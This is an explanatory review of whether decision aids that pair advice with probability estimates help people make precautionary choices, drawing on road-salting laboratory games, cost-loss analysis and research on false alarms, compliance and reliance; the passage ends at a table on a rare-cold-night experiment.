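# Decision aids that pair advice with uncertainty estimates: are they a safe support for precautionary decisions?

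## What is a precautionary decision, and what can an aid tell the person who makes it?

A precautionary decision is a choice between accepting a known loss to prevent harm and risking a larger loss that may not occur. Examples include deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, send a patient for more tests or insure a house. Decision aids are tools that help people make these choices, such as weather warnings, control-room alarms and software that reads a heart trace. Some aids give only a recommendation, such as to salt the road, take shelter or treat the patient. Others also estimate how uncertain the danger is, or how likely the recommendation is to be right. Judging whether these estimates help requires a standard for when a precaution is worth taking, and winter road maintenance provides a simple one.

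### When a precaution is worth its cost

In a computer game used in LeClerc's (2014) psychology dissertation at the University of Washington, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students managed a road company and decided each evening whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 whatever the temperature. Not salting cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing, but brought a $6,000 penalty if it didn't.

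Call the chance of a freeze p. If the manager salts, she pays $1,000. If she does not, she pays $6,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to $6,000 × p on average. Salting is the cheaper course when $6,000 × p is more than $1,000, that is, when p is more than 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. At exactly 16.7% the two courses cost the same. Writing C for the cost of the precaution and L for the loss it prevents, the general rule is:

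act when p ≥ C / L

Forecasters call C / L the cost-loss ratio. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922.

At a 10% chance of freezing, leaving the road unsalted costs the manager $600 on average, so she should not spend the $1,000 on salting. At 20% it costs $1,200, so she should salt. At 40% it costs $2,400, more than twice the cost of salting.

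The rule rests on some assumptions. It concerns averages over many decisions, so a company that a single penalty would bankrupt has good reason to salt even when the probability is below 16.7%. It also assumes that L is the loss the precaution prevents. If salting prevented only half of the damage, L would be $3,000 and the threshold would double to 33.3%. Finally, someone has to put a value on the loss, which is easy for a contractual penalty but much harder for deaths by drowning.

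### Why good advice produces false alarms

Over 100 nights, each with a 20% chance of freezing, salting every night costs $100,000. Never salting leads to about 20 penalties, or about $120,000. Salting is therefore the better choice, but on about 80 of the nights no freeze follows. Each of those nights is a false alarm, meaning a warning or a recommendation to act that is not followed by the event. The manager sees $1,000 spent without benefit on each of them, while the $20,000 saving appears only in the total.

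This problem grows as the danger becomes more severe relative to the cost of guarding against it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate when the boy in Aesop's fable should raise the alarm. Each time he does, six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf would take perhaps three sheep at $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60/$600, or 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and as many as nine in ten cries could then be false. Designers of industrial alarms reason similarly. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" that sets alarm thresholds very low to miss few critical events, so most alarms are false.

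The share of warnings that prove false over a season also depends on how often the probability of danger is well above the threshold. If every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, 45% of warnings at a 10% threshold would be false alarms. LeClerc's forecasts were less decisive, with chances of freezing between 10% and 51%. Over 60 nights, an aid that followed the cost-loss rule recommended salting 42 times, and 25 of those recommendations, about 60%, were false alarms. The forecaster had made no mistake. Roulston and Smith point out that even perfect probability forecasts produce false alarms, because an event with a true 20% chance fails to occur four times in five.

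People may still stop listening to warnings, which would give forecasters a reason to raise the probability threshold at which they issue them. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who act on a warning rises with this threshold. The simplest version assumes that a threshold of t persuades a fraction t of the public, that all forecast probabilities are equally common, and that the precaution costs almost nothing. The loss prevented is then proportional to t × (1 − t²), which is greatest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%. If everyone acted on every warning, the best threshold would be close to 0%. At the time, the UK Met Office used a threshold of about 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which the model could justify.

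It is a shaky one, since nobody had measured how obedience varies with the threshold, as Roulston and Smith acknowledge. Later evidence from driving simulators is mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some studies found that drivers comply less with collision warnings that are often false, and others found similar compliance at quite different false-alarm rates. A high threshold also has a definite drawback, because with a 58% threshold, people who face a 40% chance of a severe flood get no warning.

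### What an aid can show

The alternative to adjusting the threshold is to change what the manager sees. On a night with an expected low of 35°F and a 20% chance of freezing, there are four basic options for what to show.

| Display | On the manager's screen | Left for the manager to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Single-value forecast | Expected low 35°F | How likely a freeze is, and whether that is likely enough to salt |
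| Advice | Expected low 35°F; salting recommended | Whether the recommendation suits her own costs |
| Probability | Expected low 35°F; 20% chance of 32°F or less | The probability at which salting starts to pay |
| Advice with a probability | Expected low 35°F; 20% chance of 32°F or less; salting recommended | Why a 20% chance is enough |

The single-value forecast is the least useful of these. Water does not freeze at 35°F, so a manager who takes a forecast of 35°F literally will not salt the road on a night when she should.

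With advice, she doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but whoever did it may have used a cost-loss ratio different from hers. Suppose a manager in the next town has the same salt bill but a penalty of only $2,500. His threshold is 40%, so at a 20% probability the recommendation that is right for her is wrong for him. Roulston and Smith's main argument is that anyone who issues a forecast without a probability is making assumptions about users' cost-loss ratios and their tolerance for false alarms.

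A probability suits both managers as long as each divides cost by loss and compares the result with the number on the screen, but few people do this unprompted. Pairing the probability with advice is attractive because it seems to spare the typical user the arithmetic and still let an untypical user depart from the advice. The obvious worry is that the probability will seem to contradict advice to act, since "20%" looks like a poor reason to spend $1,000.

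### Event probability and advice confidence

Part of that worry arises because a percentage next to a recommendation can mean two things. It can be an event probability, the stated chance that the dangerous event will happen, or advice confidence, the stated chance that the aid's recommendation or answer is correct. On the night in question, the event probability is 20%. If the forecaster is sure that the chance of freezing is between 18% and 22%, confidence in the advice to salt should be close to 100%, because every value in that range is above the 16.7% threshold.

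A manager who mistakes the 20% for confidence in the advice concludes that the recommendation is probably wrong and leaves the road bare. Rejecting this sound advice costs an average of $200 a night. The misreading does the most damage when the danger is severe, because severe dangers warrant action even at low probabilities. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% chance of disaster, a reader who makes this mistake will think the advice has a 99% chance of being wrong.

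The only probability that belongs in the cost-loss rule is the probability of the event. Suppose the chance of freezing is 35% if the clouds clear and 5% if they stay, and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely. Checking the sky at midnight would reverse the recommendation to salt half the time, so confidence in the recommendation is only 50%. But if the truck has to leave at nine, the manager has to use the average chance of freezing, which is 20% and high enough that she should send it.

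AI systems that sort cases into categories commonly report a confidence score, the probability that the system assigns to its own answer. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, examined such scores for software that detects atrial fibrillation, a rapid and uncoordinated heartbeat, from a wearable light sensor. With only two possible answers, a score of 70% for "no fibrillation" means a 30% chance of fibrillation, and whether that warrants follow-up depends on the costs. In Bench's simple model, correct answers carry no extra cost, so follow-up is worthwhile once the probability of fibrillation reaches F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a needless follow-up and M the cost of a missed case. (The salting rule looks different because salt costs $1,000 even on nights when it is needed.) The threshold was 38% for patients whose yearly risk of stroke after a missed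 diagnosis was 2.5%, 29% for a risk of 3.7%, and 22% for a risk of 5.5%. A 70% score for "no fibrillation" is therefore a reason to follow up the two higher-risk groups but not the lowest-risk group. Bench calls this a toy model, and its thresholds are not a guide to treatment, but the same method can convert confidence scores into consequences with better numbers.

Expert readers get confused too. US intelligence analysts may attach two labels to a forecast: a likelihood, such as "probably", and a confidence level, which reflects the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), which apply to all US intelligence agencies, forbid analysts to put both in one sentence, "to avoid confusion". NIU (2024), a research note from the National Intelligence University, recounts how questions from senior readers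 had exposed the problem, and judges that the rule did not solve it. The note also warns that the labels are not fully independent, since it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then claim low confidence in that judgement. The note is an insiders' account with no experiment behind it, and confidence in evidence is not quite the same as confidence in advice. Still, if intelligence analysts struggle to keep two kinds of uncertainty apart, a road manager may well struggle too.

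### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties determine how useful any such number is. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the nights given a 20% chance of freezing, about 20% should freeze. In LeClerc's game, temperatures fell to freezing on about 11% of the nights with stated chances between 10% and 16%, which is acceptable. Poor calibration can lead someone who follows the cost-loss rule to the wrong decision, such as leaving the road untreated because the aid shows a true 20% chance as 12%.

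Discrimination is how well a signal separates cases that differ in outcome, for example by giving higher probabilities on nights that freeze than on nights that do not. An aid can be well calibrated without it. Suppose 50 of a winter's 200 nights freeze. An aid that displays "25%" every evening is perfectly calibrated, but the manager salts on all 200 nights, which costs $200,000. A second aid displays 5% on 100 nights, of which 5 freeze, and 45% on the other 100, of which 45 freeze. It is also perfectly calibrated, but with it she salts only on the 45% nights. She pays $100,000 for salt and $30,000 in penalties, which saves $70,000 compared with the first aid.

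Researchers who study alarms measure discrimination with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which compares how often the alarm sounds when there is a fault with how often it sounds when there is none. A d′ of zero means the alarm is no better than chance. Wiczorek and Meyer built two simulated aids for a factory inspection task in which half of the products were faulty. One aid gave the right cue 90% of the time (d′ of 2.6), and the other did so 70% of the time (d′ of 1.05).

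Even the better aid would produce mostly false alarms if faults were rare. For example, an aid might catch 90% of faults but also flag 10% of the items that have none. If one item in 100 is faulty, then among 1,000 items it would catch 9 of the 10 faults and raise 99 false alarms, so 92% of its alarms would be false. An aid can therefore discriminate well in a test with many faults and still frustrate the people who use it where faults are rare.

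### How people respond

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways of following a warning system. Compliance is taking the precaution when the aid advises it, as when the manager salts after a recommendation to salt. Reliance is not taking the precaution when the aid is silent or advises against it, as when no recommendation appears and she goes home. The two can change separately because different errors reduce them. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed studies in which false alarms reduced compliance. Misses, which are events the aid did not warn of, instead reduced reliance, and people went back to watching for the danger themselves.

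Agreement with an aid is weak evidence that the aid influenced the decision, since the manager might have salted anyway. Wiczorek and Meyer therefore measured how much people's readiness to act shifted after each kind of cue, compared with when they worked without the aid.

Research on AI advice uses the word in another sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of such advice, equates appropriate reliance with telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, as when a doctor accepts a program's right diagnoses and rejects its wrong ones. This definition works when each case has a right answer to check against, but it works badly for precautions if researchers score the advice by what happened next. On nights with a 20% chance of freezing, they would count the manager's sensible decision to salt as a mistake four times in five.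 For precautions, correct advice has to mean advice that was right given what anyone could have known at the time.

Failures occur in both directions. Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice when one's own judgement or other evidence would have led to a better decision. For example, the manager salts because the screen recommends it, even though the thermometer outside the window reads 50°F and is rising. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory example, in which people searching for cancers raised more false alarms when the computer's prompt was wrong than when they had no prompt.

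Disuse is ignoring correct advice. For example, after a week of salting unnecessarily, the manager dismisses a recommendation to salt on a night with a 40% chance of freezing. Parasuraman and Riley, who set out the modern vocabulary of misuse and disuse in 1997, wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the condition was. A design that reduces disuse by making people more obedient can easily increase automation bias, so a rise in compliance alone does not count in an aid's favour.

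### What would make the pairing safe

An aid that pairs advice with an uncertainty estimate is a safe support for precautionary decisions if it passes three tests. People should make better decisions on average with the pairing than with advice or a probability alone. They should not fail more often to take precautions against severe dangers. And the results should be tolerable when the aid is wrong.

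The average quality of decisions should be measured in a way that luck doesn't affect. LeClerc assigned a cost of $1,000 to each decision to salt, and $6,000 times the chance of freezing to each decision not to salt, regardless of the weather that followed. A manager who didn't salt at a 40% chance of freezing was therefore charged $2,400 even if it didn't freeze. The choice of comparison matters as much as the measure. If people decide better with advice and an uncertainty estimate than with a single-value forecast, that result doesn't show whether the advice alone or the estimate alone produced the improvement.

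Averages can also hide the most serious failures. Suppose the pairing leads managers to stop salting on ten nights with a 10% chance of freezing, which saves $400 a night, and on ten nights with a 20% chance, which loses $200 a night. They save $2,000 overall, but skip ten precautions they should have taken. That may be acceptable for road salt but may not be for evacuations, so missed precautions against severe dangers need to be counted separately.

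When an aid is wrong, the natural comparison is with what the same people would have done without it, and how much worse than that is tolerable depends on the stakes. Suppose the screen shows an 8% chance and no need to salt, on a night when the true chance is 40%. Leaving the road bare then costs $2,400 on average, compared with $1,000 for salt. A manager with no aid might have checked the thermometer and salted the road.

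## Does adding a probability to advice improve people's decisions?

In laboratory games, people who see advice with a probability make better decisions than people who see the advice alone, but not clearly better decisions than people who see only the probability. Most of the evidence comes from a computer game about salting roads, which researchers have altered and rerun since 2004.

### The road-salting task

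Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, devised the game and tested it on 51 students at Pennsylvania State University. Each student ran a road company through three 30-night months. Salting cost 1,000 tokens, and the penalty for leaving the road unsalted on a freezing night ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays. The cost-loss ratio therefore ranged from 50% to 10%, so no single cut-off temperature suited every night of the week. The researchers picked one month at random and paid students a dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left in that month.

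One group saw the forecast low for each night and knew only that forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. Another group also saw the standard error for that night and was told that the temperature would fall within that distance of the forecast two times in three. The last group saw both the standard error and the probability of freezing. Both groups with extra information made choices that raised their expected profit and lowered their risk. The researchers detected no further gain from adding the probability to the standard error, but with 15 to 19 students per group, they could easily have missed a modest one.

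The advantage was clearest in the first month and had faded by the third. Learning may explain some of that, but so may the weather. Information about uncertainty can only improve a decision on nights when the forecast leaves room for doubt, and the later months had fewer such nights. In the first month, a perfect player and one who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have disagreed on six nights out of 30, compared with two or three in the later months.

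Participants in that study received no advice. LeClerc, working with the psychologist Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, added advice in his version. The penalty was always $6,000, so salting was worth the cost when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students played 120 nights and learned the actual temperature after each decision. Some of them had a "Decision Support Aid", which the instructions described as a computer system that weighed the forecast, its uncertainty and the costs. The aid followed the cost-loss rule, so a student who followed its advice every night would have played perfectly.

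LeClerc scored each decision at its average cost, so luck did not affect the score, and called a student's average score over all nights the mean expected decision value. The student's shortfall is the difference between that value and the cost of perfect play.

The students earned course credit, plus $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000. Perfect play earned about $5 to $10. A student who salted every night would finish with exactly $24,000 and win no cash, the same as one who went bankrupt. All the groups in the first three experiments were paid this way, so the payment scheme doesn't explain the differences between them. But it may have led all the students to take more risks than a real road manager would.

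### Optimal advice barely helped

For the first experiment, LeClerc recruited 304 psychology students and dropped 20 whose guesses at each night's temperature suggested they weren't taking part seriously. One group saw only a single-value forecast. The others saw that forecast along with a probability ("20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or the aid's recommendation.

Forecast quality changed halfway through the game. On 60 nights the forecasts missed by 3.3°F on average, and on the other 60 they missed by 6.5°F. Some students got the accurate forecasts first and others got the poor ones first. The order made enough difference that the main comparison covers only the 150 students who began with accurate forecasts.

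These students fell short of perfect play by an average of $205 a night with the frequency, $223 with the probability, $293 with the advice and $330 with the forecast alone. Both numerical formats did significantly better than the forecast alone, but the advice did not. The frequency format also did better than the advice, though the difference was barely significant, and the difference between the probability and the advice was not significant. Trust in the forecasts followed the same order, averaging 2.8 on a five-point scale with the frequency, 2.6 with the probability, 2.2 with the advice and 2.1 with the forecast alone.

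Students who were shown a probability were better at telling which nights needed salt. When the chance of freezing was below 17%, they salted on 16% of nights, compared with 26% for students who weren't shown one. At 17% and above, they salted on 77% of nights, compared with 70%, although they salted less often than the other students when the chance was just above 17%.

When LeClerc asked for their strategies, only 2 of the 155 students who had seen a probability or a frequency described anything like dividing the cost by the loss to find a cut-off. Those in the probability group who named a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly double the right one. So the numbers helped people rank the nights by danger, but gave them little idea of how high the probability should be before they took precautions. The advice did tell them when to take precautions, which makes its failure more puzzling.

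The doubled forecast error may be part of the explanation. When the forecast low is 35°F, a larger typical error makes a freeze more likely, so a manager who knows that the forecasts have become worse should salt more. Students who were given a probability did so. On 22 nights when salting was the right choice under both kinds of forecast, they salted 64% of the time with accurate forecasts and 72% with poor ones. Students who weren't given a probability salted less with poor forecasts, 58% of the time compared with 63%. They seem to have concluded that the forecasts were bad and acted on them less often.

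The aid gave the students little reason to think otherwise. Throughout the poor-forecast period the chance of freezing was between 26% and 51%, so the aid recommended salting every night. With an average chance of 36%, about two in three of those recommendations would be false alarms. The advice was still right each time given the odds, but students watching the results must have felt that the aid would recommend salting whatever the forecast.

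The students who began with the poor forecasts gained nothing measurable from any of the formats.

| Average shortfall per night | Accurate forecasts, seen first | Poor forecasts, seen second | Poor forecasts, seen first | Accurate forecasts, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $91 | $355 | $452 | $165 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | $400 | $165 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | $382 | $169 |
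| Forecast alone | $140 | $521 | $453 | $179 |

LeClerc attributes this to lost trust. Students who had already received the poor forecasts rated the accurate ones 2.4 out of 5, while students who received the accurate ones first rated them 2.9. Lost trust could explain why the formats made no difference later in the game. It is a less convincing explanation for the opening month, when students had no earlier forecasts to judge by and those given a probability still did no better than those given the forecast alone. In these data, probabilities protected against the effects of forecast error only for people who had first received a run of good forecasts, although Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) put the protective effect in the title of their journal article, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*.

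The average student in every group also did worse than a manager who ignored the forecast and salted every night. That manager would have fallen short by $76 on the nights with accurate forecasts and by nothing on the nights with poor ones. Adding a probability reduced the losses from gambling too much, but most of those losses remained.

### Explaining the advice did not rescue it

The students may have ignored the aid because they didn't know how it worked. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc gave one group the full calculation, including the break-even point of 16.67% and the rule that followed from it. A second group read a plain explanation of why following the advice would pay in the long run even though it would often look wrong on a given night, with a comparison to tossing a coin. Both texts appeared in the instructions and again between months. A third group got the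 advice without an explanation, and a fourth got only the forecast.

On nights when the forecast was accurate, perfect play would have cost about $924. Average nightly costs were $1,075 for the group given the calculation, $1,074 for the group given the long-run account, $1,082 for the group given plain advice, and $1,094 for the group given only the forecast. Neither these differences nor the differences in trust were statistically significant.

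The advice helped somewhat on nights when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold. Students with plain advice chose wrongly 35% of the time on those nights, compared with 41% for students with the forecast alone. But failing to salt at a 20% chance costs only $200 on average, so avoiding mistakes near the threshold hardly changes the overall figure. Mistakes at a 40% or 50% chance cost much more, and the advice did little to prevent them.

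LeClerc suggests that people want information they can fit to their own tolerance for risk, and that advice based on someone else's threshold feels irrelevant. That is plausible for hurricanes, where households differ in what they stand to lose, but less so for a game in which every player faced the same costs and some had just read the calculation behind the advice. A simpler possibility is that players grew tired of the false alarms. LeClerc found that students followed the aid for an average of only three nights before first going against it.

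### Advice and a probability together

The third experiment split 178 students into three groups. One saw the advice with a probability, another saw the advice with a frequency, and a control group saw only the forecast. Both groups that saw advice did clearly better than the control group. Their decisions cost an average of $1,034 a night with the probability and $1,054 with the frequency, compared with $1,121 with the forecast alone.

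LeClerc concluded that combining advice with a probability "led to the highest decision quality" of anything he had tested. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because no participant saw the advice alone or the probability alone. Probabilities without advice had already led to better decisions than the forecast alone, so the whole gain could have come from them.

Borrowing the missing groups from the earlier experiments doesn't settle the matter, because results varied too much between batches of students. The control groups saw the same kind of display each time, yet their shortfalls on accurate-forecast nights were $140, $170 and $197. Those differences are about as large as the $49 a night that a probability saved on such nights in the first experiment. Taken at face value, the comparison slightly favors the probability alone, with a shortfall of $91, over advice plus a probability,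 with a shortfall of $110.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) had themselves reached the more cautious conclusion three years before the dissertation. Their conference summary, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that adding recommendations to uncertainty estimates did not improve performance beyond the estimates alone.

### Fewer false alarms or an honest number

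If students ignored the aid because of false alarms, one possible remedy was to raise the threshold for advising salt, as Roulston and Smith had proposed, so that fewer warnings proved false. Another was to keep the correct threshold and add the probability to the advice. LeClerc compared the two remedies in a further experiment with 388 students, of whom he analysed 354. The game lasted 60 nights, and a penalty of $5,000 made 20% the correct threshold.

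He programmed four versions of the aid, which advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students with an aid also saw the probability, and a control group saw only the forecast. To measure the aid's influence, he compared how often each student's choices matched its advice with how often the average control student's choices did. If the average control student matched the advice on 40 of the 60 nights, a student who matched it on 48 would get a compliance score of 48/40, or 1.20. A score of 1.00 means that the advice changed nothing. As he describes it, the score covers advice not to salt as well as advice to salt, so it combines what Meyer calls compliance and reliance.

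| Aid advises salting from | Nights advised | Share that were false alarms | Freezes missed (of 18) | Cost per night if always obeyed | Actual cost and compliance score, advice alone | Actual cost and compliance score, advice with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $963 | $1,084 (1.05) | $1,028 (1.06) |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $920 | $1,050 (1.11) | $991 (1.20) |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $963 | $1,033 (1.10) | $994 (1.23) |
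| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,138 | $1,042 (0.99) | $997 (1.00) |

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found that adding the probability to advice given at the correct threshold cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. Both changes were statistically significant, but a rise in trust was only marginally so. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing a probability, which slightly reduced false alarms, made no significant difference to cost, compliance or trust. LeClerc and Joslyn presented these results as evidence that adding a probability is more effective than slightly reducing false alarms.

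The first half of that conclusion is the best direct evidence from the road-salting game that adding a probability to advice helps, because the two groups differed only in whether they were given the probability. The second half rests on a weak test. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%, a change students might not have noticed, and it tripled the number of missed freezes. No night had more than a 51% chance of freezing, so no threshold could have produced an aid that was usually right when it advised salting. People might well follow advice more often if the aid could identify dangerous nights with more certainty.

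The results at 40% show why higher compliance isn't always an improvement. A student who followed that aid every night would have paid $1,138 on average, more than the $1,084 paid by students without any aid. Students who saw the aid's advice with a probability didn't always follow it. They scored 1.00 for compliance and paid $997, about $140 a night less than if they had always obeyed. Across all four versions, the probability helped people whether or not the advice was worth following. It raised compliance at the two middle thresholds and barely changed it where the advice was worst.

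Comparisons between thresholds call for caution because the groups had different targets. To be fair to students with bad advice, LeClerc paid each group for reaching the balance that obeying its own aid would have produced, which was $15,000 with the best aid and $0 with the worst. The comparison of advice with and without a probability at the same threshold does not have this problem.

### Which half does the work?

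Two later studies included all four displays: forecast or background information only, a probability, advice, or both. Joslyn and Grounds (2015), in *The use of uncertainty forecasts in complex decision tasks*, reused the road-salting game and made some versions harder by adding a third option with its own rules. Some students also got forecasts well below freezing, where the right choice was obvious and a probability might have distracted them. People with uncertainty estimates did better overall, and neither change reduced their advantage. But when forecasts turned unexpectedly colder, decisions became worse, and people with specific advice had the advantage.

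Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, used a simpler game with no weather in it. In each of 100 rounds, a player either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. For half of the 240 students, the cost was 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of loss was above 75%. For the rest, it was 25 tokens, and paying made sense above 25%. All the students knew that the chance of loss would average 50%. Depending on their group, they also saw the probability for that round, advice on what to do, both, or neither. They earned about $17 each, including $5 for showing up.

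A player who knows only the 50% average should always buy the cheap precaution and never the expensive one. Bolton and Katok call this default the status quo action. A forecast is useful mainly when it gives a player reason to depart from that default. The table shows how often players made the best choice.

| Best choice in that round | Neither | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
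| Buy the expensive precaution (departure from default) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Skip the expensive precaution (default) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Buy the cheap precaution (default) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Skip the cheap precaution (departure from default) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Adding a probability to advice raised the share of players who left the default when they should have, from 62% to 82% with the expensive precaution and from 68% to 91% with the cheap one. Both increases were very unlikely to be due to chance. Players also stuck to the default three or four percentage points less often when it was right, but this drop was not significant. Adding advice to a probability made no significant difference in any comparison.

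The combination's overall lead is smaller than these figures suggest, because the default was right most of the time. If all probabilities had come up equally often, players with the expensive precaution would have chosen best in about 80% of rounds with advice alone, 83% with a probability alone and 83% with both. With the cheap precaution, the figures would have been 83%, 82% and 85%. Showing a probability affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

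For precautions, this matters most in the third row of the table, where the danger was worth guarding against at probabilities of 25% or more. In that case, 87% of players paid when given advice alone, compared with 83% when given both advice and the probability, and 78% when given the probability alone. The differences are modest but worrying, because fewer players paid when they were shown a probability.

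Advice alone was much more useful in Bolton and Katok's game than in LeClerc's road-salting game, most likely because players without it had less to go on. In LeClerc's game, the forecast temperature tracked the probability of freezing very closely, so a student without the aid could already tell a risky night from a safe one. In Bolton and Katok's game, a player without a probability or advice knew nothing about the round. The Washington students' results don't show that advice is useless, because those students already had most of the information it carried and quickly lost faith in it.

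That loss of faith showed up in Bolton and Katok's data too. They counted how many earlier forecasts had proved wrong in hindsight, whether false alarms or misses. The more wrong forecasts a player had seen, the less likely they were to leave the default when the next forecast justified it. The effect was more than 50% larger for players who had advice without a probability. This may be because a flat recommendation looks like an error when it turns out badly, whereas an 80% chance allows for the other outcome. Bolton and Katok favour an explanation along these lines, although past errors also made players who could see the probability somewhat less willing to leave the default.

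A follow-up with 118 students at a different university tested whether explaining the advice could replace showing the probability. Telling players how the advice followed from the cost, the loss and the probability did not significantly improve their choices, though it slightly reduced the effect of past errors. As before, showing players the probability made them more willing to buy the expensive precaution when it was worth buying, but this time it also made them significantly more likely to buy it when it wasn't. Two laboratories using different games have now found that explaining advice did not make it work better.

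### Beyond students playing for small sums

Nearly all of these players were university students playing for a few dollars. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, ran the road-salting game with 261 American adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. Their average age was 34, and each earned a dollar however well they played. They saw the forecast alone, with advice or with a probability, but never with both advice and a probability.

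Adding a probability did not produce a statistically significant reduction in the overall cost of participants' decisions, but part of the earlier pattern remained. People given a probability salted the roads on 16% of the nights that didn't need it, compared with 25% for everyone else, and on 67% of the nights that did, compared with 61%. Flat pay may have weakened the result by giving participants no financial reason to work hard at the game, and the change of population may have weakened it too. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't separate their effects.

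The Met Office Weather Game, an experiment on ways of presenting probabilistic forecasts, gives some support for showing people a probability. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge reports that information about uncertainty improved players' decisions and did not confuse them when the plain forecast was enough to decide on. The experiment did not test pairing a probability with advice.

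A bigger difference between all of these games and an evacuation is how much practice people get. The students made 60 to 120 quick decisions and saw the result of each one within seconds, so they could learn what a 20% chance feels like. A family on the coast may face a mandatory evacuation once in ten years. LeClerc compares his students' neglect of the aid with Hurricane Ike in 2008, when 40% of residents stayed despite an evacuation order and a warning of "certain death". He grants that people may ignore such orders for reasons unrelated to how forecasters word them, and adding a probability would not remove those reasons.

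The uncertainty estimates shown to participants were also accurate. LeClerc and Roulston and colleagues drew each night's temperature from the same distribution that produced the stated uncertainty, and Bolton and Katok drew each loss with exactly the probability shown. Participants could therefore only gain by taking the estimates seriously, but users of a real aid can't count on that.

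## Does a stated probability make people gamble when the danger is unlikely but severe?

An accurate probability can still do harm if it is low, because a small chance may not worry people enough to act, even when the danger is severe enough to justify a precaution. Someone who would follow the advice "evacuate" may decide to stay after reading "evacuate: 10% chance of flooding." In two versions of the road-salting game, students who saw a probability skipped precautions that other students took.

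### Nights just above the threshold

In his first three experiments, LeClerc looked separately at the nights closest to the 17% threshold for salting. Leaving the road unsalted was a mistake when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, and salting it was a mistake when the chance was 10% to 16%.

| Experiment | What students saw | Left the road bare at 17–23% | Salted at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|
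| First | Forecast alone | 51% | 30% |
| First | Advice | 51% | 22% |
| First | Probability | 65% | 10% |
| First | Frequency | 54% | 21% |
| Second | Forecast alone | 52% | 29% |
| Second | Advice | 43% | 27% |
| Third | Forecast alone | 55% | 27% |
| Third | Advice with probability | 60% | 17% |
| Third | Advice with frequency | 51% | 13% |

In the first experiment, students shown a probability left the road unsalted on 65% of the nights that narrowly needed salt, compared with 51% for students given advice and for those given only the forecast. They also wasted much less salt on the nights that narrowly didn't need it. At the middle of each range, skipping a needed salting costs $200 on average and salting needlessly costs $220. Compared with the advice group, the probability group therefore lost about $28 a night when salt was narrowly needed and saved about $26 a night when it narrowly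 wasn't, so an average score would barely show the extra missed saltings.

Adding advice to the probability did not clearly correct this. In the third experiment, students given both the advice and the probability left the road untreated on 60% of the nights in the upper range, compared with 55% for the control group. With fewer than 60 students in each group, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real increase of ten points.

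LeClerc describes the combination of advice and a probability more favourably than his figures warrant. He writes that it preserved the advantage of advice, namely "less risk-seeking at low probabilities for which precautionary action was merited". In the second experiment, advice alone cut these risk-seeking mistakes from 52% to 43%. But in the third, students given advice and a probability made slightly more of them than the control group.

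Combining a probability with advice looks better when each group is compared with the control group from its own experiment. The probability alone raised the rate of skipped precautions by 14 percentage points and the combination raised it by 5, so the advice may have offset part of the increase. But the two experiments used different students, and in Bolton and Katok's game, which tested both displays side by side, adding advice to a probability made no significant difference.

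### One very cold night

Skipping salt when the chance of freezing is 20% is an inexpensive mistake. LeClerc's experiment on rare weather, which analyzed data from 286 students, also let players make a more expensive one. They could spend $2,000 on a special salt that worked at any temperature. If they didn't use it and the temperature fell to 0°F or below, they paid a $12,000 penalty, even if they had put down ordinary salt.

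Late in the first month, forecast temperatures dropped sharply. On one night, the chance of 0°F or below was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group. The table shows how many students bought the special salt that night.

| Chance of 0°F or below | Forecast low | Students with the forecast alone | Students with the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6°F | 28% | 15% |
| 17% | 5°F | 38% | 17% |
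| 24% | 3°F | 74% | 18% |
| 31% | 2°F | 83% | 29% |

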